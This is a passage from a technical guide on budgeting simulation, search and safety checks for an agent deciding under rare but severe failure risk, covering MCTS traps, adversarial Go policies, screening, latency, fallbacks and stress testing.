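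The models also answered questions about pictures and could use a video generator as the simulator. Five of the nine used it on fewer than 1% of the questions. When models did use it, they often simulated a single guess and treated a plausible result as confirmation, even if the guess was wrong. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several explanations and comparing each with what the agent can observe. The agent with the database could simulate a normal migration, one with a full disk and one with a corrupted file, and see which best matches the real server's readings. It would learn almost nothing from simulating only the normal migration and seeing it succeed.

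Much stronger models have appeared since, and training can improve how agents use simulation. In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose how many steps to simulate before each action, with a penalty for every simulated step. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 85% of a set of simulated household tasks, compared with 68% for the same model trained only to imitate experts.

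That training could still teach an agent to skip the checks that matter most here. It first labels each situation with the number of simulated steps that best helps the model predict an expert's next action, after subtracting the penalty. If the experts in the examples always migrated immediately and nothing went wrong, their action would be easy to predict without simulation, so the label would be zero.

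### More search with a wrong evaluator

Searching further from a branch is often the easiest check, because the controller already has the tools. But the search usually scores new situations with the same evaluator that scored the old ones. If the evaluator misjudges a whole class of situations, a larger search mostly produces more wrong scores.

The best evidence comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network that estimates who will win. The attacking program loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

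| KataGo's simulated runs per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of the two largest settings, so those rates are approximate. Ten million runs take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Search helped because it can correct the network once it reaches a position where the capture is obvious. But KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. By then, extra search could detect the threat but could not find a way to escape it.

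KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with these rings. The retrained program soon reliably beat the original attack. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 runs per move and 17.5% at 100,000.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, each against newly trained attackers. The table gives the results with 65,536 runs per move.

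| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| More practice from ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training the attacker and the defender | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer | 78% |

All three of these attacks used some form of the ring. Human players find the variations about equally easy to handle, but training against one did not protect the programs from the next. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack took little computing, but a new attack always worked, often after much less computing than the defender's training had used.

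A second evaluator may share the first one's weaknesses. The vision transformer had a different design from KataGo's usual network, and Tseng and colleagues trained it only on its own games, yet it had the same weakness. They suspect the cause is self-play training, which both programs used. Two predictors of database failure fitted to the same logs could also share errors.

Suppose the agent uses two checks, each with 70% detection and 1% false alarms, and backs up if either raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, together they detect 91% of failures and are worth about 2.04. If both miss the same failures, the second check leaves detection at 70%. A direct reading from the server is more likely than a second predictor to catch failures that the first predictor misses.

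A search can favor plans that its evaluator overrates, because it picks the plan with the highest score. This can happen by accident in a database migration, even though no opponent is looking for the evaluator's weaknesses. Suppose ten migration plans are equally good and the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest score will be overrated by about 1.5 on average, or by about 2.5 if there are 100 plans.

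More search can make decisions worse even when the evaluator is perfect. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, prove this for artificial two-player games in which every mistake gives the opponent a winning position. Deep in such a game, the share of winning positions is almost the same after a good first move as after a bad one. If a search spreads its runs evenly and averages their results, the moves therefore become harder to tell apart as it goes deeper. The proof requires an extremely large exploration constant, about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 positions with results between −1 and 1, so it does not describe a well-tuned search. In experiments, they found the same effect under a wider range of conditions.

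### Traps that averages hide

Averaging can also hide a danger only a few moves away. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a *level-k trap* as a position from which the opponent can force a win within k turns, counting both players' moves. Such traps are rare in Go until late in the game but common in chess. At the 47th turn of 200 grandmaster games, about 12% of the positions allowed a move into a trap of level 5 or lower.

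An exhaustive search tries every sequence of moves to a fixed depth, so it always finds a trap within that depth, but Monte Carlo tree search often misses it. In one chess position, Monte Carlo tree search valued a move into a level-5 trap at −0.066 and its preferred move at −0.056, on a scale where a certain loss is −1. Ramanujan and colleagues then started the search inside the trap and let it examine ten times as many positions as the exhaustive search had needed, but its estimate stayed above −0.15. For level-7 traps, some runs found the forced win and others missed it.

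If one of the opponent's 30 replies wins by force and the others leave the game level, the average over all replies is about −0.03. The search's estimate doesn't fall much until it concentrates on the winning reply, and in a deeper trap it has to do this several times in a row. It also spends much of its effort searching too far ahead. In a level-5 trap, nearly 70% of its runs went deeper than the forced win.

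A companion paper, *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012), covers *soft traps*, which lead to a large disadvantage instead of a certain defeat. At least one soft trap occurred in 52% of the 50 grandmaster games analysed. Soft traps resemble most real losses more closely than traps that lead to certain defeat, since a company can usually survive a bad migration.

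One solution is to add short exhaustive searches to the tree search. Baier and Winands, in *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids*, tested three places to do this:

- *During playouts*, the program searches a few turns ahead before each move. It plays a forced win if it finds one, avoids forced losses where it can, and otherwise moves at random.
- *During selection*, it runs a short exhaustive search from any position that has received a set number of visits.
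- *During backup*, it searches only after a run has reached the end of a game inside the tree. It then checks whether the alternatives to a losing move also lose.

Searches during selection and backup can record a forced win or loss as proven, so later runs cannot average it away. Searches during playouts only make each run's result more accurate, and the program still averages those results. All three types of search recognise only finished games and use no evaluator, so an evaluator's mistakes cannot affect their results within the depth they search.

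These searches take time away from ordinary runs, and the best place for them depends on the game. A program that searched during playouts won about 73% of Connect-4 games against the same program without the searches, but only 27% of games in Breakthrough, where players race pieces across a board. When it searched during selection instead, it won about 62% of Breakthrough games. Searches during backup happen less often, so each can go deeper, and they use no time in parts of the tree where no game ends.

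A later study, *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids with State Evaluations*, adds an evaluator to the short searches. Its strongest version uses these searches to set the priors of new positions. The searches then depend on the evaluator, but they can direct early runs to a dangerous move that would otherwise start with a very low prior.

An engineer can check the database plan with a short exhaustive search. Suppose three steps remain after the migration starts, with ten possible events at each step. A simulator can try all 1,000 sequences. If exactly one destroys both copies of the data, the search will find it, while 200 runs that choose events at random have an 18% chance of finding it. The search shows only that the loss is possible, so the controller must then multiply the probabilities of the events in that sequence to find how likely it is. With six steps there are a million sequences, so the engineer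 should begin the search at the last point where the agent can still turn back.

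## Setting the compute and latency budget, and testing the result

The time a search takes depends on how many simulated runs it needs, how long each run takes and how many can run at once. An engineer can work out all three before building anything, and the resulting search time often rules out the simplest design.

### How many runs a rare branch needs

As noted earlier, about 3,000 ordinary runs give a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure at least once. Measuring its probability takes far more. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of runs as

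N > (1 − μ) / (μ ε²)

where μ is the probability and ε is the relative error. For a probability of 0.001 and an error of 10%, this comes to about 100,000 runs. The ε here is a typical error, so the estimate lands within 10% only about two times in three. Landing within 10% in 95% of searches takes about 384,000 runs.

If each run takes 10 milliseconds and the runs go one after another, 3,000 runs take 30 seconds, 100,000 take 17 minutes and 384,000 take just over an hour. For a probability of 1 in a billion, the formula gives 100 billion runs, which would take about 32 years.

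Choosing the right action rarely requires estimating the probability of failure to within 10%. In the database example, with a loss of 10,000, one failure in 3,000 runs gives migrating at once an estimated value of about 6.7. Backing up is worth 7, so one observed failure is enough to make the right choice. The controller can also stop at the first failure, which cuts the average search to about 950 runs. But if the true chance of failure were 1 in 10,000, migrating at once would be the better action, and 26% of these searches would still hit a failure and lead to an unnecessary backup. The closer the true probability is to the threshold of 1 in 3,337, the more runs the controller needs to determine whether it is above or below that threshold.

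### Reducing delay without reducing computing

The table shows ways of organising the same 100,000 runs.

| Method | Delay before the decision | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 100 processors at once | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Results stored and reused for 50 similar migrations | 17 minutes the first time, then almost none | 17 minutes, or 20 seconds per migration |
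| Runs done the night before | Almost none | 17 minutes, plus runs for migrations that never happen |

Parallel runs work this well only if they are independent. In Monte Carlo tree search, 100 simultaneous runs cannot use one another's results, so each is less useful. Reusing stored results reduces both computation and delay, but the results go out of date. A failure rate measured with last month's migration tool may not apply to this month's version, so the controller should store the tool version and server type with each result and discard the result when either changes.

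To reduce both delay and computing for a new decision, the search must use fewer runs. Importance sampling can reduce the number needed. In the earlier example, 200 well-chosen runs were as accurate as about 50,000 ordinary ones.

### A cheap screen before an expensive check

Most migrations are not worth examining closely. A *screen* tests every decision using few resources, and only the flagged ones go on to a check. Suppose the screen uses resources worth 0.02, in the same units as the gains, and the check uses resources worth 1. If the screen flags 3% of migrations, the average use per decision is 0.02 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.05, a twentieth of what checking everything would use.

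The design misses some failures because it detects a failure only if both stages catch it. If each stage catches 99% of the failures that reach it, together they catch 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. At 90% per stage, the total falls to 81%.

The system can instead skip the check and back up whatever the screen flags. The table compares the designs, assuming the check raises a false alarm on 1% of sound migrations. Each gain is the average improvement, after costs, over the better action for a system with neither a screen nor a check.

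| Design | Failures caught | Gain at a loss of 1,000 | Gain at a loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every migration | 99% | −0.03 | 1.87 |
| Screen, then back up if flagged | 99% | 0.89 | 2.79 |
| Screen, then check if flagged | 98% | 0.94 | 2.75 |

At a loss of 10,000, the second stage makes the result slightly worse. About one in 30 flagged migrations would fail, so a check that misses 1% of failures leaves an expected loss of about 3.3, while skipping the backup saves only 3. The check helps when the loss is smaller or when responding to a flag uses more resources than a backup, for example because a person has to investigate.

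Only flagged decisions wait for the check. If the screen takes 20 milliseconds and flags 3% of decisions for a 30-second check, the other 97% wait only 20 milliseconds, and the average wait is about 0.9 seconds. DreamGuard, at 16 to 34 milliseconds per action, is fast enough to be a screen.

Detection rates can also change after an engineer measures them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that wrong outputs from stronger language models pass a fixed check more often, and recommends remeasuring the check's error rates whenever the model changes. It also finds that adding language-model judges can make a system more likely to accept a wrong answer if the judges share blind spots.

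### When waiting is a loss

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) distinguishes environments that stay the same while an agent reasons, as in most coding tasks, from those that keep changing. A database mostly stays the same, but its users may be waiting. Suppose each minute of waiting adds a loss of 0.1. A perfect check that takes 17 minutes then adds a loss of 1.7, which reduces the check's value from 2.997 to about 1.3. If the loss from waiting is more than about 0.18 per minute, the system should back up without running the check.

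In driving, the loss from delay can rise very suddenly. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, give the stopping distance of a car as

v² / (2a) + vL

where v is the speed, a is the strongest braking and L is the delay between sensing and acting. At 50 km/h, a delay of 200 milliseconds adds 2.8 metres. They ran a neural network on simulated city routes and held back its commands by a fixed time. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed 92–100% of its routes. At 200 milliseconds it completed 0–8% and collided in 83–100% of runs. Each setting had only 12 runs, but a change this large is unlikely to be chance.

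Weng and Yun then used extra computing only where a missed detail mattered most. The network normally processed a reduced camera image and switched to the full one within 5 metres of a traffic light. This cut red-light violations to 15, from 42 when the network always used the reduced image. The simulation supplied the locations of the lights, which a real car would have to get from a map.

Language-model agents face the same problem on a longer timescale. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on six types of video game, scoring progress from 0 to 100. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response, and a model called Jev took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev in five of the six types when the game paused for each response. When the game kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51.

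Pan and colleagues recovered some of the slower model's advantage by using it before the game. GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average rose to 24.19, with no calls to the slower model during play. An engineer could do the same for migrations by having a slow model study past failures and write a short list of conditions that always require a backup. The engineer could also run both kinds of model together. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) reports that an agent with a fast reactive process and a slower planner beat agents with only one of them as time pressure rose.

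Average delay is a poor guide to safety, because the harm comes from the slowest responses. *COLA* (2023) shortened the slowest responses of two self-driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. In simulation, the cars then came dangerously close to other road users 72.7% and 47.3% less often, respectively. An engineer should therefore limit the delay of the slowest 1% of decisions, or an even smaller share, as well as the average delay.

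The deadline can also vary with the situation. *D3* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2022) describes driving software that sets deadlines according to its surroundings and adjusts its computation to meet them. Over 50 km of challenging scenarios, it had 68% fewer collisions than the same kind of software using earlier scheduling methods.

### What to do when time runs out

A controller with a deadline needs a *fallback*, an action it takes if the search has not finished by then. Many systems have one by accident. In the games Pan and colleagues used, for example, the previous command stayed in force until a new one arrived, so Mario kept running towards an enemy while the model computed whether to jump.

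Returning the best action found so far is an obvious fallback, and a dangerous one for rare losses. If a deadline interrupts the search after 200 ordinary runs, migrating at once will usually look like the best action, because no run has failed yet. A safer procedure is:

1. *Choose the fallback before the search starts.* For the database it is backing up first. The agent should confirm that it has the space and permissions to do so.
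2. *Leave enough time to carry it out.* If the old server shuts down at noon, the backup takes 20 minutes and the migration takes 30, the search must end by 11:10.
3. *Require evidence to depart from it.* At the deadline, the agent migrates without a backup only if a completed check has made failure unlikely enough.
4. *Start no irreversible step that the agent cannot finish in time.* Stopping halfway through a migration may be worse than either finishing it or never starting.

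The agent should also record every use of the fallback. If it falls back on 20% of decisions, the budget is too small or the search is too slow, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Budgets for language-model reasoning

Much recent work on budgets concerns when a language model should stop reasoning, and most of it counts all errors equally.

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set an acceptable error rate instead of a length limit. The method monitors a signal such as the model's confidence in its current answer. It stops the reasoning when confidence passes an upper threshold, or when confidence is rising too slowly to suggest the model will solve the problem. To choose thresholds for both stopping rules, it measures error rates on a small set of problems with known answers and adds a margin because the set is small. It then picks the thresholds that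 cut the most reasoning while keeping the adjusted error rate within the user's target.

The test used competition mathematics, with 50 calibration problems and the random split repeated 40 times. Errors on new problems stayed below the target with the margin but often exceeded it without the margin, because the thresholds fitted the 50 problems too closely. The lower threshold saved the most when many problems were too hard for the model. It was less reliable when the calibration problems needed short reasoning and the new ones needed long reasoning.

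The upper threshold's loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The lower threshold's loss is the share of the remaining steps at which the model would have had the right answer. Neither loss depends on how much harm a mistake would cause. If 0.1% of migrations fail, an agent could meet a target error rate of 1% by predicting, without any reasoning, that every migration will work.

A designer could put real losses into the method by scaling them from 0 to 1, so that losing the data counts as 1 and an unnecessary backup as 0.0003. But the method would then need many calibration cases. A set of 50 migrations has a 95% chance of including no failure, and even if none of the 50 fails, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, some 200 times the rate at which backing up becomes worthwhile. By the rule of three, the designer would need about 10,000 migrations without a failure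 to show that the rate is too low to justify a backup.

Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, study agents that answer questions by looking up documents, with hard limits on tool calls and generated text. At each step, the controller can search, split the question or answer. It scores each option by estimating how much progress the option would make, subtracting a penalty that depends on the remaining budget, and dividing by the resources the option would use. They call this score a value of information, but it is hand-built and does not measure the expected improvement in a decision.

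With the model Qwen3-32B, the method gave the best answers in 7 of 16 combinations of question set and budget, and tied for best in 2 more. In a timing test, it averaged 15.23 seconds per question, compared with 20.91 for the tree search it builds on. A larger budget did not always help. On one question set, the score fell from 0.60 with two tool calls and 300 tokens (word fragments) of output to 0.56 with three calls and 500 tokens. The method takes extra care not to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, but its scores measure only how closely an answer matches the reference, so wrong answers that match equally well count the same, whatever losses they would cause.

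He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, weight errors by their consequences. One of their examples contrasts a mistake in documentation with a faulty database migration, which an ordinary benchmark counts as one failure each. They show that the best use of a fixed budget is to give extra computing to the tasks with the highest

severity of a failure × increase in the chance of success

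They could not predict the second factor before a task was attempted, so their scheduler ranks tasks by severity alone. A small language model rates severity from the task description.

On 300 real software problems, the scheduler sent a quarter to strong systems and the rest to weak ones. The success rate on the most severe tasks was 51.1%, compared with 19.4% when tasks were assigned at random and 29.0% when they were assigned by predicted difficulty. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at about 18%, so the gain came from shifting successes to the tasks where failure would do the most harm.

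The severity model could also serve as a screen. Across six collections, it rated none of the 110 most severe tasks as low severity, so the true rate of that mistake is probably below 2.7%. It rated some of them as medium, including 5 of 44 in the main collection. Nobody measured actual harm, so the "most severe" label comes from another model that had seen the correct fix. The main results use severity weights of 0, 1 and 2, but a designer would need a much wider scale for a database, where the worst loss is thousands of times the ordinary gain.

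Models by themselves reason only a little longer on more severe tasks. He and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini reasoned only 20–31% longer on the most severe tasks than on the least severe, and that Qwen3-8B's reasoning length was unrelated to severity. Those models are no longer current, so an engineer should repeat the measurement on the model in use.

*Give Up to Get More* (2026) finds that adapting the budget to early results gains little when the budget is small relative to the difficulty of the task. Rare failures are an extreme case, because a short search usually finds none, so the controller has nothing to adapt to.

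### Testing with planted failures

Testing a controller by waiting for real failures is too slow. If 1 migration in 1,000 fails, seeing 300 failures takes about 300,000 migrations. An engineer can instead plant a failure of known probability in a simulator and check whether the search responds to it. Each search on such a case counts as a trial even if the failure doesn't occur, and 300 searches without a miss show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%.

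1. *Build the cases.* Some should contain a failure likely enough to justify a backup, and others should contain one too rare to justify it. The planted failures should differ in cause and depth. At least one should consist of many tiny accidents, and one should be something the language model does not usually propose. A few cases should include an imagined catastrophe with no mechanism.
2. *Hide the answers.* The controller should get only the information it would have in use. Tuning and final testing need separate cases, since thresholds that fit one set can fail on the next.
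3. *Sweep the budget.* Run every case at several budgets, from far too small to clearly excessive.
4. *Plot four curves against the budget:* misses, false alarms, delay (including the slowest 1%) and the loss of ordinary performance on cases with no danger worth acting on.
5. *Convert everything to the same units and add it up.* The best setting has the lowest total expected cost.

The table applies this to a controller that uses ordinary sampling at 10 milliseconds per run. One migration in ten has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000, and the rest have a 1-in-100,000 chance. Waiting loses 0.1 per minute. A miss means the agent migrates when it should back up, and a false alarm means it backs up unnecessarily.

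| Runs | Misses | False alarms | Delay | Loss on a low-risk migration | Average loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 82% | 0.2% | 2 s | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.0% | 10 s | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 3.0% | 30 s | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 4% | 0.1% | 50 s | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 100 s | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 30,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5 min | 0.50 | 0.50 |

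The best of these settings is 5,000 runs. An engineer who looked only at misses would choose 30,000, which is almost as bad overall as 200. False alarms rise and then fall as the number of runs increases, because one failure triggers a backup at 3,000 runs but two are needed at 5,000. Testing only a small and a large budget would not reveal this peak in false alarms.

The test also needs enough searches to tell the settings apart. With 300 searches per setting, a measured miss rate of 4% could easily reflect a true rate of 2% or 6%, so the difference between 3,000 and 5,000 runs would show up in the false alarm rate but not in the miss rate.

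The same sweep works for any other setting, such as the tail fraction in CVaR, a pruning limit or the screen's threshold. If the controller already keeps the failure branch with its stated probability, more runs should make little difference to its choice. If misses fall steeply as the budget grows, the branch is probably reaching the comparison only by chance.

### Searching for failures nobody planted

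Planted failures cover only dangers that somebody thought of. Other methods search a simulator for sequences of events that make the system fail. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* lists three goals for them: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how likely failure is.

*Adaptive stress testing* serves the second goal. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose chance events, rather than the system's actions, to try to make the system under test fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the search a large reward if a run ends in failure, and otherwise subtracts a measure of how far the run was from failing. It also adds the logarithm of the events' probability at each step, so that likely failures score higher than improbable ones. The method requires control of the simulator's random numbers, but no access to the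 system's internal workings.

They applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters and found near mid-air collisions in 18 of them. They started from encounters likely to end that way, so the 18% is not a failure rate in normal traffic. The details were more useful than the count, because they showed that several near-collisions happened when the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond. In the other 82 encounters, they could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had just missed one.

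A second version runs the old and new systems side by side on the same random numbers and rewards failures that occur only in the new one. This is useful for testing a change of settings. For the database, it could look for the most likely events in which a controller with a smaller budget destroys data that the previous controller would have backed up.

A search for the most likely failure can keep finding the same one. Corso and colleagues instead estimate the probability of failure. They train a program to cause failures, then weight the results as in importance sampling. They tested this on a controller that balances a pendulum and fails in about 2.5 of every 100,000 runs. With 50,000 runs, ordinary sampling had an average error of 99%, compared with 11% for the learned method. These errors were measured against an estimate from 5 million ordinary runs, which is itself uncertain by about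 9%, so the learned method did about as well as the test could measure.

That result used four trained samplers together. In a second version of the task, a single sampler tended to learn only one of the two directions the pendulum could fall, and it underestimated the failure rate by about half. Using two samplers cut the average error to 10%. A database can fail in more ways than a pendulum, and Corso and colleagues report that their methods stopped working when they had to control many kinds of random disturbance at once.

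For language-model applications, *STELLAR* (2026) breaks inputs into features of style, content and disturbance, then evolves combinations that produce faulty responses. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses past results to choose each new test, and groups failures with a common cause into *failure modes*. An engineer can fix a failure mode and add it to the planted cases that the next version must pass.

*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, is the fullest treatment of these methods. A talk at JuliaCon in July 2025 covered its contents, and MIT Press scheduled the printed edition for November 2026. The book covers searching for failures, estimating their probability, and reachability analysis, which computes every state a system could reach. Where this is feasible, it can show that a failure is impossible in the model, which sampling cannot do.

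### Finding the fault

When a planted failure gets through, the pattern of misses across budgets and the search log usually narrow down the cause.

| Fault | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The controller prunes the failure | Misses at every budget; the log shows the dropped branch | Scale the pruning limit by the possible loss |
| No run draws the failure | Misses fall as runs increase; repeated searches disagree widely | Keep the branch with its stated probability, or use importance sampling |
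| The model never proposes the failure | Misses at every budget; the log has no trace of the branch | Add known failures, and ask what could have caused a failure |
| The evaluator misjudges the danger | The branch gets many runs but keeps a good score | Read the real system, or add a short exhaustive search |
| Averages leave out the sampling weights | The estimated failure rate matches the rate used in simulation | Log each run's weight and apply it everywhere |
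| Imagined losses take over | Most checks go to disasters with no known mechanism | Bound losses, and group branches by cause before capping their budgets |
| The search stops before a useful set of checks | No single check appears worthwhile, but running several changes the choice | Value related checks together |
| The screen is too strict or too loose | Misses never reach the check, or people approve flags without looking | Reset its threshold using the losses from misses and false alarms |
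| Decisions arrive late | Average delay is acceptable, but the slowest 1% miss the deadline | End the search earlier and prepare the fallback first |
| Stored results are out of date | Misses rise after a change of model, tool or server | Discard old results and measure error rates again |
| Too few cases set the thresholds | Results are good on the tuning cases and worse on new ones | Use more cases and add a margin for the small sample |
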